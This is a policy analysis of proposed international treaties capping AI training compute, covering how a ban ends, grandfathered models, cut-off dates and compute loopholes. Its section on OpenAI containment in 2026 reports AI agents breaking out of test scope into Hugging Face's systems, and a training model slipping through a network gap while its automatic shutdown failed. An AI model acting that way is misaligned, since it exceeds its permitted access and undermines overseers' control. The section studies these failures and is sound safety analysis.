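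The timing of the project reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it, because the experts would have to build their record on existing models and on new ones below the cap. If the hardest problems appear only at higher levels, even a very good record would leave some doubt about the first model above the cap.

Finke's July 2026 paper is about how such a ban should end. It distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the compute limit when met, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. Finke judges the possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much freedom they leave states, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. Finke gives accuracy the most weight and precedent the least. The table gives Finke's ratings on the first three criteria.

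| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom left to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| States create a global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations advance far enough | High | Medium | Medium |
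| A later body specifies the conditions | Not rated | Not rated | High |

A global project is easy to verify because everyone can see whether it exists, but its existence is little evidence of safety. It would improve safety indirectly, by letting its members spend more on precautions without losing a race. They would still have to decide when the project itself should stop or continue. Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would remain under the original limit. If the treaty named a country as an essential member, that country could keep the limit in force for everyone else by refusing to join.

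Finke recommends a first phase of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for further development. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to agree to them. If they had not agreed after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more or end it. The organisation would write the conditions but would not train models. This is an improvement on the MAGIC proposal, which does not specify who would decide whether the laboratory had proved its models safe.

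Requiring the parties' consent protects them from conditions that are too strict or too lax, but it could cause a deadlock. A government that wanted to resume large training runs might reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is shorter than most treaties require. The worry is that a country outside the treaty might acquire enough chips to catch up with the leading members. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre took about four months, so a member could leave and respond before the outsider's new facility was ready. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave the clause out.

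Writing a good safety test may be the hardest part. One candidate that Finke describes is to pay people to make an AI system produce harmful output. In a published trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours on one system, and none found an attack that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A secretive laboratory that relied on a small group of vetted testers could easily have approved the system after the first round.

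### Containment at OpenAI in 2026

A joint laboratory would also have to keep its models contained while it trained and studied them. OpenAI, one of the best-funded AI companies, failed to do this in July 2026. During cybersecurity tests, some of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the agents were trying to complete the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that two models took part and that the main one was an unreleased research model. OpenAI also found evidence that its training might have accidentally encouraged some of the behaviour.

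OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It separated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. It also extended its automatic monitoring, which had covered the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous but not every run in which a model could use tools. The company estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20 per cent to the compute needed for the activity it covered, and said that the security work as a whole had caused great expense and delay.

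These changes did not prevent another failure on 20 September. A model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

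OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it could confirm that it had closed the gap and could test its defences further. It abandoned training the model involved, although its reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) later reported that training had restarted with tighter security and no internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

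OpenAI now also wants a written safety argument before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents the thorough, evidence-based arguments used in other dangerous industries as a goal. It acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A joint laboratory would face the same difficulty, and MAGIC's requirement of proof is stricter.

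These incidents show that money and skilled staff do not guarantee containment, and that a model can cause harm outside the laboratory before anyone releases it. A promise that a joint laboratory would only do research and keep its models to itself is therefore a weak safeguard. The incidents do not show that a joint laboratory would end in catastrophe, since none of the agents came close to taking over the world and people eventually stopped them.

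MAGIC would avoid some of OpenAI's mistakes. Its computers would have no internet connection, so a gap in the filtering software could not let a model out in the same way. MAGIC would also have less reason to hurry. OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the July break-in and had left some work unmonitored. This fits the theory that competition makes laboratories careless, although an organisation without competitors could have made the same errors.

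International or public control would not solve the problem by itself either. OpenAI disclosed that models had exceeded the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute began on 25 July. Of the 19 events the institute identified, two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another company's. They were less serious than the July break-in because they took place in simulated networks that the institute controlled, but they happened while a public body was in charge.

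MAGIC's secrecy could make incidents harder to discover and correct. OpenAI published accounts of its failures, and outsiders looked for more. TechSpot noted that the research group Transluce had reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website, though the company had not confirmed this. A treaty creating such a laboratory would need to let staff report incidents to independent inspectors without risking prison, and it should let any member state halt a run without the others' agreement.

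## What may owners still do with models trained before the treaty?

Even if a treaty exempted no laboratory, many powerful models would already exist when it took effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the number has certainly grown since. A higher cap would affect fewer owners. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP in 2025, and Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a limit of 10^27. The TAISC draft sets a lower cap, which would affect many more owners. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, took roughly 4×10^24 FLOP to train, about 40 times that cap.

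A treaty can treat these models in several ways, listed here from strictest to loosest.

| Treatment | What users lose | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the model | All use of it, including for research | Hidden copies |
| Store it unused | All use of it, at least for now | Theft, or a government that leaves the treaty and switches it on |
| Allow use under monitoring | Some privacy, and all later improvements | Dangerous uses that inspectors fail to recognise |
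| Allow use and limited further training | Large improvements | The same, plus whatever the owner can add within the limit |
| Leave it alone | Nothing | The owner can train it further without limit, so the cap binds only new models |

### Deleting or switching off old models

Miotti's draft is the strictest. Its main articles ban possession and make no exception for older models, so the owner of M would have to erase it and any backups. Its ban on transfer would stop the owner from giving M to a public safety institute instead.

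Miotti expects the parties to lower the cap at their yearly reviews as training methods improve, so the rule could require the destruction of more models over time. If they lowered it from 10^24 to 3×10^23 FLOP, a company that had lawfully trained a model with 5×10^23 FLOP the year before would have to destroy it. Under the MIRI draft, a lower cap would affect only later training.

Deletion is hard to check. If each of M's 100 billion weights takes two bytes, the model is a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could watch the owner erase every known copy and still not know whether an employee had kept one. Serving M to millions of people takes many chips, which inspectors could find, so deletion would probably end large-scale use. It would do much less to stop a small group with a stolen copy and a few chips.

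Storage would keep M available for safety research or an emergency in which people badly needed it. The MIRI draft includes storage only as a fallback. If the technical body cannot verify what a cluster of chips is doing, Article VII requires the owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors then check that they stay off. M would stay in storage until verification methods improved, unless the owner had other chips whose use inspectors could verify.

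A treaty could also let owners keep using a model but ensure that this use can be stopped quickly. *Keep the Future Human* describes metered inference, in which an authority licenses a model to run for a certain time or number of operations. If each licence covers only a short time or a few operations, the authority can turn the model off by not renewing the licence. Miotti would require states to prepare and regularly test emergency plans, which might include cutting off customers' online access to a dangerous model. Both methods work best when one company holds the only copy of the model.

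### How much further training the MIRI draft allows

The MIRI draft lets owners use old models and train them a little further. It limits that training mainly by defining any training of an AI created before the agreement takes effect as post-training, whatever its purpose (Article II(7)). The earlier text on the *If Anyone Builds It* website has the same rule. Without this rule, an owner could train an old model on another trillion tokens of general text, call this pre-training, and stay below the cap of 10^24 FLOP.

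Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, the limit set in Article II(9). Together with the general approval rules, this creates three levels for a run on M.

| Compute used in the run | Share of M's original training compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Less than 0.2% | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | 0.2% to 2% | Advance report, whitelisted methods, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
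| Above 10^23 FLOP | More than 2% | Banned without a carve-out |

The shares are the same for gpt-oss-120B, which took about as much compute as M. For DeepSeek-R1 the limit is 2.5 per cent of the original compute.

The allowance is larger than it looks from these percentages. By the usual rule of thumb, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train M on about 167 billion tokens, the equivalent of more than a million books. A small amount of well-chosen training can greatly change a model's abilities, and an owner could use the allowance to add recent knowledge, train M for a specialised task or correct harmful behaviour.

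The post-training limit is also harder to enforce than the cap. The 16 H100s that anyone may keep unmonitored would take five years to reach the cap but only six months to reach the post-training limit. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer would use the chips more efficiently and with 8-bit numbers, which shortens the six months to about ten weeks. Someone with a copy of M and half a million dollars' worth of chips could therefore exceed the limit within a year without using a monitored data centre. Doing so would be illegal, but inspectors would have to learn of it another way, such as from a whistleblower.

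The treaty is less clear about useful projects that need slightly more compute than the post-training limit. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to adapt M to medical scans with 2×10^23 FLOP, which is twice that limit and a fifth of the cap. Article IV(4), the clause on carve-outs, does not mention the post-training limit. The technical body's power to authorise carve-outs is probably broad enough to cover the hospitals, but the drafters should still say so, since adapting an existing model is usually much cheaper than training a new one.

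### Why the drafters allow continued use

Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for restricting only large modifications. Owners have published the weights of many models above the cap, so governments cannot realistically stop people from using them. But large-scale retraining takes many chips, which governments can find and monitor.

This argument is convincing for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, but it does not explain why the owner of an unpublished M may keep running it, because a government could order a company to shut down a model that exists only in its own data centres. For unpublished models, the drafters rely on their broader wish to keep current AI in use, and they describe their agreement as a compromise between effectiveness and what governments might accept.

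A treaty that shut down private models but tolerated published ones of similar ability could also be unfair, because it would penalise the companies that had kept their weights secure. Owners who saw such a treaty coming might publish their weights to keep their models in use.

### Running an old model under inspection

A large data centre and its chips could remain privately owned. Article V gives the parties 120 days to bring every cluster above the 16-chip limit into facilities declared to the technical body. A company with only a hundred chips might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud-computing customers already do.

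Inspectors would then need to tell inference from training. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange data much faster than chips that only run one. Slow network cables could therefore make a data centre nearly useless for training while still letting it serve M to customers. Scher and colleagues also suggest cameras, measurements of power and heat, and devices on the chips. Owners might have to declare what their chips were doing, and the technical body could rerun some of the declared work to check. These checks could expose customers' data or military secrets, so the drafters want verification methods that reveal no more than inspectors need.

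Customers would probably notice little of this, except that M would no longer improve much. But inspectors would learn mainly that nobody was using the chips to train M, and much less about what M was doing for its users. Scher and colleagues admit that it is far easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence.

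The drafters thought this acceptable because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to such research. Models have improved much since then, and a treaty that began now would grandfather the newer ones too. If one of them could do a large part of AI research by itself, letting its owner run it freely could defeat the purpose of the training limits. Governments would then need the more invasive controls on inference that the drafters hoped to avoid by acting early.

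In practice, the MIRI draft monitors only large-scale use of old models, so smaller users would face no inspections. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, over six times as much as M's weights take up, so a small firm with a copy of M could run it on its own premises.

The right to run old models on a large scale also depends on membership in the agreement. Article I would deny unsupervised AI infrastructure to states outside it. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, remove or disable its large clusters, and help the other members certify that it could no longer deploy systems above the agreement's thresholds, presumably including M. Companies in a country outside the agreement could still rent monitored chips in a member state, although Scher and colleagues mention bans on this and on online access to AI models as possible further steps. These rules give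 governments a reason to stay in the treaty, but they also mean that a company could lose the use of a lawful model because of a dispute between its government and the other members.

### Would anyone test the old models?

Article XIII lets the technical body require tests of AI models "created via declared training or post-training" within the agreement's limits. This would not cover M as it stood when the agreement began. If M's owner later declared a post-training run of 5×10^22 FLOP, the resulting version would be covered. A run of less than 10^22 FLOP would not have to be declared, so the new version would apparently not be subject to testing. MIRI's summary also describes the article as a power to test new models.

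This does not fit well with Scher and colleagues' reasons for the tests. They point out that someone might discover a way of prompting an old AI that makes it perform much better on an important measure, and they want the technical body to track such progress. To do that, its staff would have to test old models that nobody had retrained. They could download the ones with published weights, but for a private model like M they would need the owner's permission or a power that Article XIII does not give them.

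The tests are also meant only to show whether the treaty's thresholds need to change. If the technical body found that a retrained M could help someone build a biological weapon, it could lower the limits on future training. It could also publish the details if the Director-General thought this necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. But the draft contains no clear power to withdraw a finished model from use unless the model amounts to superintelligence. A treaty that allows people to keep using dozens of powerful models should probably include such a power.

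### One limit per run, or one for the model's lifetime?

The articles of the MIRI draft limit each training run separately and set no limit on the total across runs. But elsewhere in the paper, Scher and colleagues say they restrict "total training FLOP", so they may have intended a stricter limit.

If M's owner carried out ten runs of 9×10^22 FLOP, each would be legal, and together they would use 18 per cent as much compute as M's original training. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could stop approving them at any point. But runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. With 5,000 H100s, a run just under that size takes less than an hour and a half. A hundred such runs would take less than six days and use almost 10^24 FLOP, ten times the post-training limit, and the owner would not have to report any of them.

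Inspectors at the data centre would surely notice a hundred consecutive runs. They could argue that these were really one run, since the draft broadly defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. The owner could reply that the definition does not specify when one process ends and the next begins. The technical body can propose a clearer definition, and would need to do so early.

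The simplest fix is to count all the training a model has received since the treaty began. M would then have a single allowance of 10^23 FLOP, or 2 per cent of its original compute, however the owner divided it. The treaty would also have to specify whether ten copies of M, each retrained for a different job, shared one allowance. Somebody would need to keep a record of every version, which is feasible for a private model but very hard for one that thousands of people have downloaded.

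A treaty could also count all of a model's training, including its original training, against the cap. M has already used five times the cap, so its owner could not train it at all, even to fix a fault. An older model trained with 6×10^23 FLOP would have 4×10^23 left, four times what the MIRI draft allows in one run. This method treats old and new models alike, but it would need an exception for safety repairs.

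### What the other proposals leave open

The other proposals give owners much less guidance. PauseAI (2024) wants an international agency to approve both large training runs and the deployment of models. It would allow deployment only after tests had found no dangerous capabilities. Its proposal has no rule for existing models, so it is unclear whether a company that already offers a model to the public would have to apply for approval. If so, the agency might have to test dozens of models at once, and users could lose access while they waited. But a dangerous model could stay in use if models released before the treaty were exempt.

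PauseAI warns that old models can become more dangerous, because new ways of running them could drastically change what people can do with them. It suggests that governments consider restricting the publication of such methods.

Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published *A Narrow Path* in 2024, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Its summary sets out new laws and institutions to control AI development but does not mention existing models. Scholefield and colleagues describe the limits in Bilge's TAISC draft as limits on development, which leaves open what owners could do with models they had already developed. With a cap as low as 10^23 FLOP, the answer would affect a very large number of companies and their customers.

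### The EU's grace period

The EU AI Act, which is already law, gives providers extra time to bring existing models into compliance. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but Article 111, as adopted in 2024, gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rules began to apply. DeepSeek-R1 came out early enough to qualify for the extension, but gpt-oss-120B did not, because OpenAI published it on 5 August 2025.

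The EU thus gives old models extra time rather than a permanent exemption. This works because a provider can still do most of what the Act requires after training, such as writing documentation or, for the most powerful models, testing for serious risks and improving security. But if a treaty banned possessing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, a grace period would only postpone M's deletion, because the 5×10^24 FLOP used to train it cannot be reduced afterward.

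The same article is more lenient for many high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act applies to a system that was in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Similarly, the MIRI draft's testing rule does not cover an old model until the owner declares further training. This approach is reasonable if the main danger comes from changes to a system, but less so for a model like M, which may have dangerous abilities that nobody has found yet.

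A treaty could use the EU's two-year method for duties that owners can still carry out. It could let M's owner keep running the model from the first day, provided that within a year the owner secured the weights against theft and submitted M for the tests that Article XIII now reserves for newly trained versions.

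## Which models count as existing, and would a cut-off date start a rush?

If a treaty sets no cut-off date, the default in general treaty law is Article 28 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (United Nations, 1969). Under that article, a treaty does not normally bind a state in relation to acts it completed, or situations that ended, before the treaty entered into force for that state.

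If a company finished training M before the treaty took effect, the training is a completed act, but the company still keeps M's weights and runs the model for customers. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), from which governments developed the Convention, explains that a treaty applies to a situation that continues after the treaty enters into force, even if the situation began earlier. So from the day it takes effect, a treaty could forbid the company to keep or run M without being retroactive. The ban on possession in the Miotti draft would work this way, although an owner who had to delete a previously lawful model might still consider the ban retroactive.

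The Commission cites the case of Raymond De Becker, a Belgian journalist convicted of wartime collaboration before Belgium joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The European human rights commission could not review his trial, but it could consider the ban on publishing that still applied to him.

States can also make a treaty retroactive, and sometimes a treaty's purpose implies that it is. In the 1920s, an international court found that a protocol protecting concessions in former Ottoman territory covered violations from before the protocol existed, because otherwise it would have been useless when the owners most needed it. A government could make a similar argument about a model that a rival trained the day before an AI treaty took effect. That argument would probably fail under the MIRI draft, which expressly provides for the further training of older models.

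### When does the treaty begin?

The MIRI draft uses entry into force as its cut-off but doesn't specify when that happens. By default, under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force once every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound, so the last state to agree would determine the cut-off for everyone. Entry into force can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START nuclear treaty in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994. The Vienna Convention itself took more than ten years.

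For a state that joins later, the treaty takes effect on the day it joins. Suppose the treaty starts in 2028 for the United States and China, and a third country joins in 2030, a year after a company there trained a model as large as M. Its government has not breached the treaty, but it is unclear whether the model was "created before this Agreement entered into force", since that could mean before 2028 or before 2030. If it means before 2030, a country could stay outside the treaty until its companies had trained the models they wanted. Waiting would be risky, because Scher and colleagues would deny outsiders AI chips and allow force as a last resort, but a single calendar date for all countries would still be clearer.

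### Half-finished, hidden and derived models

A date alone does not determine which models are old. The MIRI draft settles some of the difficult cases better than others.

| Case | Treatment in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training is half finished on the date | A run above the cap must stop; the status of the unfinished model is unclear |
| The owner never disclosed the model | No rule; owners must declare chips, not models |
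| Someone trains an old model further | Settled: this is post-training |
| Someone merges two old models | No rule |
| Someone distils a new model from an old one | No specific rule; the result appears to be a new model, subject to the ordinary cap |

Suppose M's training has used 2.5×10^24 FLOP when the treaty takes effect. The run is already above the cap, so the government must report and stop it. But developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so the owner would still have a working but weaker version of M. If this version counts as an AI created before the treaty, the owner may keep using it and train it a little further.

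For a smaller run, counting an unfinished model as existing can be stricter than counting it as new. A company might have used 4×10^23 FLOP of a planned 9×10^23 by the cut-off date. If the model is new, the whole run is below the cap and can continue with the inspectors' approval. If it already exists, the remaining 5×10^23 FLOP counts as post-training and is five times the limit for that. The company would then have been better off starting after the cut-off date. The drafters could avoid this by treating a run that crosses the date as one run and comparing its total compute with the cap.

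The age of a hidden model is harder to check. Parties must register their larger chip clusters within 120 days, including the chips' locations and serial numbers, but nobody has to register a model. A company could therefore train a model illegally and claim that it already existed. Scher and colleagues plan to monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100s from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. On their assumptions about training speed, a cluster of 900 chips could train M in about 65 days, possibly before any inspector arrived. Inspectors would then have to work out the model's age from records that its owner controlled.

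Fine-tuning, which is post-training on a fairly small set of examples, causes little trouble in the MIRI draft, because the same limit applies to a model and to any fine-tuned version of it. It matters more where old models have privileges that a new version might lose. The law firm Simmons & Simmons discussed this problem under the EU AI Act in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, and favoured postponing the Act's rules for general-purpose models, partly to give legal certainty to companies that modify other developers' models.

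Merging can combine two models without any training. The simplest method averages their weights:

new weight = a × (weight in model 1) + (1 − a) × (weight in model 2),

where a is a number between 0 and 1. This usually works only if both models have the same design and descend from the same original. For two versions of M it takes about 3×10^11 operations, far below every threshold. It probably isn't a training run at all, because the MIRI draft defines one as a process that optimises a model's parameters by search or learning, and a plain average does neither. Two teams could each fine-tune M with 9×10^22 FLOP and merge the results. The merged model would contain the effects of 1.8×10^23 FLOP of post-training, although no single run had exceeded the limit of 10^23. It might not be as good as a model trained with the full amount in one run, but the drafters should still decide whether to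 add the figures together.

The legal article *How to Count AIs* describes a similar difficulty in deciding which AI caused an accident, since AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge. Identifying a model for a treaty is easier in one respect, because drafters can define it by its weights and ignore the many running copies.

A model distilled from M normally starts from random weights, so it seems to fall under the cap rather than the post-training limit. Producing a trillion tokens of answers would take M about 2×10^23 FLOP of inference, which the draft does not count as training. The draft's definition of AI development methods includes generating data, so the technical body could still leave distillation off its list of approved methods, but that would affect only runs above 10^22 FLOP.

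A fairly simple way to test whether a model descends from an earlier one would be to check whether its training started from random numbers or from the earlier model's weights. Inspectors could check this in the code that developers must submit for larger runs. Fine-tuned and merged models would then count as descendants of the models they were made from, and a distilled model would count as new. This is a reasonable rule for keeping records, but it is a poor guide to danger because a distilled model can also inherit abilities.

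### Why developers might rush

A cut-off date would give developers a reason to rush their training runs. Without one, a developer usually has a good reason to delay an expensive run. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, waiting a year saves two thirds of it. A cut-off removes that option, because a model finished even a day late is illegal. A model finished in time can stay in use indefinitely, and competitors can't train a better one to replace it. The developer's chips would also be more useful for training before the date, since afterwards they could do little but run old models. Governments might encourage the rush, because the treaty would preserve whatever lead their companies had on the day.

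Under the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could train M in about 14 hours. In six months it could perform 1.5×10^27 operations, about 300 times M's training compute. A developer would also need enough data and staff, and might not be able to carry out a training run of that size well at short notice. But even one much stronger model, trained in a hurry and barely tested, could be what the treaty was supposed to prevent.

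The incentive to rush depends on what owners may do with the models afterwards. Under Miotti's draft, they would have to delete every model above the cap, so a last-minute training run would be worth much less. They could still use the model until the treaty began, save its answers for distillation, or hide a copy. The MIRI draft lets them keep using the model, which is better for customers but makes a rush more attractive.

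### Rushes before other rules

Environmental rules offer some evidence, because they often treat old equipment more leniently than new. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, found that sales of heavy trucks rose sharply just before American emission standards for new trucks took effect in 2007, then fell by a similar amount. Buyers had apparently bought early to avoid the cost of complying. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that North American truck production rose by 20 to 23 per cent in the six months before an earlier deadline, though they thought other uncertainties might have contributed.

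The evidence for such a rush is mixed. ERM (2022), a consultancy, compared heavy vehicles with cars and light trucks around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014. Its models of production and sales generally did not support a rush followed by a slump, although some effects were statistically significant. Even if a rush happens, it may matter little in the long run. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards*, published by the research organisation Resources for the Future, found that the early purchases before 2007 had very little effect on emissions in 2022.

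The evidence from fishing is more worrying. In *The blue paradox*, McDermott, Costello and colleagues (2018) used satellite data to track boats around the Phoenix Islands in the Pacific, where the government planned to ban fishing in a large reserve. After it earmarked the area, fishers more than doubled their effort. The extra fishing set the reserve back by the equivalent of a year and a half of the ban. An emLab article by one of the researchers, also titled *The blue paradox*, describes a similar reaction among American landowners, who cut down trees in anticipation of restrictions meant to protect woodpeckers.

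An AI treaty resembles the fishing ban more than the truck standards. Someone who missed the truck deadline could still buy a truck at a higher price, but a developer who missed the cut-off could not train above the cap. Model weights also don't wear out as trucks do. But there are far fewer AI developers than truck buyers or fishing boats, so governments could watch them more easily.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B three days too late to qualify for the EU AI Act's two-year extension, which is weak evidence against a rush. But this is only one model, and the extension was worth much less than permission to keep using a model that nobody else could train.

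### What could prevent a rush

The parties could move the cut-off back to the day of signature, or to the day they announced talks. Once the treaty took effect, owners would have to shut down or delete any model above the cap that they had trained after the cut-off. This requirement would not be retroactive in the sense of Article 28, because it would apply only to holding and running the model after the treaty took effect. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly uses an earlier date, recognising only states that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers.

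An earlier cut-off removes most of the reward for rushing, and nobody has to police training in the meantime. But developers can often see a signing coming, so they might rush sooner. A date before anyone expected talks would avoid this, though it would take away models that companies had trained in good faith. A government whose company had just finished an excellent model would probably object, much as Japan fought at the Washington naval talks of 1921 to keep its new battleship Mutsu. Owners would also have a strong motive to lie about a model's age.

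A register of models would make such lies harder. Each owner could send the treaty body a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file of model weights. Inspectors could later recompute the hash to check that the file was the same, but they could not recover the weights from the hash. Any model missing from the register would count as new.

The register would have to close by the cut-off date. If owners had 120 days after the treaty began to register models, as they do for chips, the company with 900 H100s could train M secretly and still register it in time. Changing a single weight changes a model's hash, so owners would need to keep separate records of fine-tuned versions. Some owners might register hundreds of unfinished models as a precaution, and governments might not want to disclose secret military ones. A register would do little about a rush before the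 cut-off, since owners could register every model they trained during it.

Another method is provisional application. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force. The International Law Commission noted that states often do this when a matter is urgent. The parties to an AI treaty could apply the training limits on the day they signed and leave the slower work of moving chips until later. Unless they agreed otherwise, however, a state could end its provisional obligations by telling the others that it did not intend to join. The MIRI draft requires a withdrawing party to give a year's notice, but that requirement might not apply while the treaty is only provisionally in effect.

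Provisional application would also require a change to the MIRI draft's definitions. Under the Convention, a treaty that states apply provisionally has not yet entered into force. If a company trained a model during this period in breach of the limits, the model would still count as "created before this Agreement entered into force", and the company could claim the treatment meant for existing models. Moving the cut-off to the first day of provisional application would prevent this.

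Even without such an arrangement, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention forbids a state that has signed a treaty to defeat its object and purpose before it enters into force, unless the state has made clear that it will not join. A state that has already agreed to be bound has the same duty, as long as entry into force is not unduly delayed. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

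This duty is too vague to stop most training. One more model like M would hardly defeat the purpose of a treaty that already allowed dozens, though a run of 10^27 FLOP might. The article also refers to acts of the state and does not specify whether a government must restrain private companies. The duty would not help during negotiations either, because the governments that adopted the Convention left out the International Law Commission's proposal that it begin when states agreed to negotiate.

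States would need a separate freeze on large training runs while they negotiate the treaty. This could be a short political agreement that doesn't require ratification, with a limit well above the eventual cap so that ordinary work could continue. It would need some monitoring before the treaty's inspectors existed. Scher and colleagues want governments to locate clusters of more than 1,000 H100s before their agreement begins. Together with the notices of large runs in their gradual plan, knowing where these clusters are could support a freeze on the largest runs, though smaller runs would be missed.

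A freeze could still cause a rush if developers heard about it in advance, so governments would have to announce it and start it on the same day. That leaves little time to win over companies or reluctant allies. The country in the lead might also be content to let the talks drag on, since the freeze would protect its position without the inspections that a treaty would bring. An expiry date would put some pressure on the negotiators, but if they had not reached a deal by then, developers could resume training before the cut-off date.

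## Can an old model become much more capable within the rules?

A cut-off date determines which models count as old, but it doesn't limit how capable they will be five years later. If M's owner could keep improving it without a large training run, the cap would block one route to more capable AI and leave others open. Critics could then fairly say that grandfathering had greatly weakened the cap.

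The owner could train M a little further, give it better instructions and tools, let it compute for longer on each task, or use its answers to train a new model. Researchers often express the benefit of such changes as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. After a change with a gain of 10, M would perform like a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP. The gain depends heavily on the test, and a change that produces a large gain in mathematics may produce almost none in law.

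### Further training

Pre-training leaves a model with abilities that it uses unreliably. M's training data probably included thousands of careful proofs, but it also included many hasty answers, and M can imitate either. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers makes the careful approach more likely. Developers have used it to produce reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps, identify some of their own mistakes and change their approach before answering.

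*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites a tenfold gain for reasoning models on three tests of science and mathematics, meaning that an ordinary model of similar scale would have needed ten times the training compute to match them. This figure combines the effects of extra training and much longer answers. The tests also have answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on problems of that kind.

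M's owner could not count on another tenfold gain, because most strong models in 2026 are already reasoning models and an M trained recently would already include this improvement. The danger is that somebody discovers another method with an equally large effect after the treaty begins. Scher and colleagues worry particularly about innovations that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because such innovations might arrive with little warning.

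The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is fairly strict compared with what developers have done. DeepSeek made its reasoning model, R1, by training its earlier V3 model further. Scher and colleagues put V3 at 3×10^24 FLOP and R1 at about 4×10^24, which suggests that the further training took around ten times the limit. Both figures are rounded, so the true amount could be much smaller, but the limit would probably have prevented that training or forced DeepSeek to find a method that used less compute. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors could also refuse any method not on the whitelist. The draft controls post-training better than the other three ways to improve M, provided that the technical body prevents owners from splitting a large run into many small ones.

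### Better prompts and tools

Better prompts, tools and other software can make M more capable without changing its weights. A prompt is the text a user or company gives a model to work from, and a good one might include worked examples or tell the model to check its answer. Tools let the model do things it does badly alone, such as doing exact arithmetic, searching recent documents or checking whether a program works. Other software can divide a long job into parts, keep notes and have the model retry what failed.

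Davidson and colleagues surveyed such methods, along with fine-tuning, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Those numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the models of that time often had to be told to work step by step, and today's do so unprompted. Newer evaluations usually change the model and its software together, so it is difficult to say how much a model like M would gain from better tools alone.

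The MIRI draft would not require permission for any of this. Its definition of "methods used to create frontier models" expressly excludes prompting and anything else that does not change a trained model's parameters. The draft is less clear about research on prompting. Article VIII restricts improvements to methods for *training* general-purpose AI, but according to the commentary, the ban should also cover advances in the algorithms used in inference. Someone looking for a much better way to prompt M could not tell from the articles whether the work was legal and would have to ask the technical body.

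Even a clear ban would address only part of the problem, because much of the improvement in tools would come from ordinary software companies that connect M to their databases or build a better program for testing code. Stopping that would mean regulating much of the software industry and losing much of the benefit that grandfathering is supposed to preserve. If M did become dangerous through better tools, lowering the training thresholds would not help, because M's owner would not be training anything.

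### More computation per task

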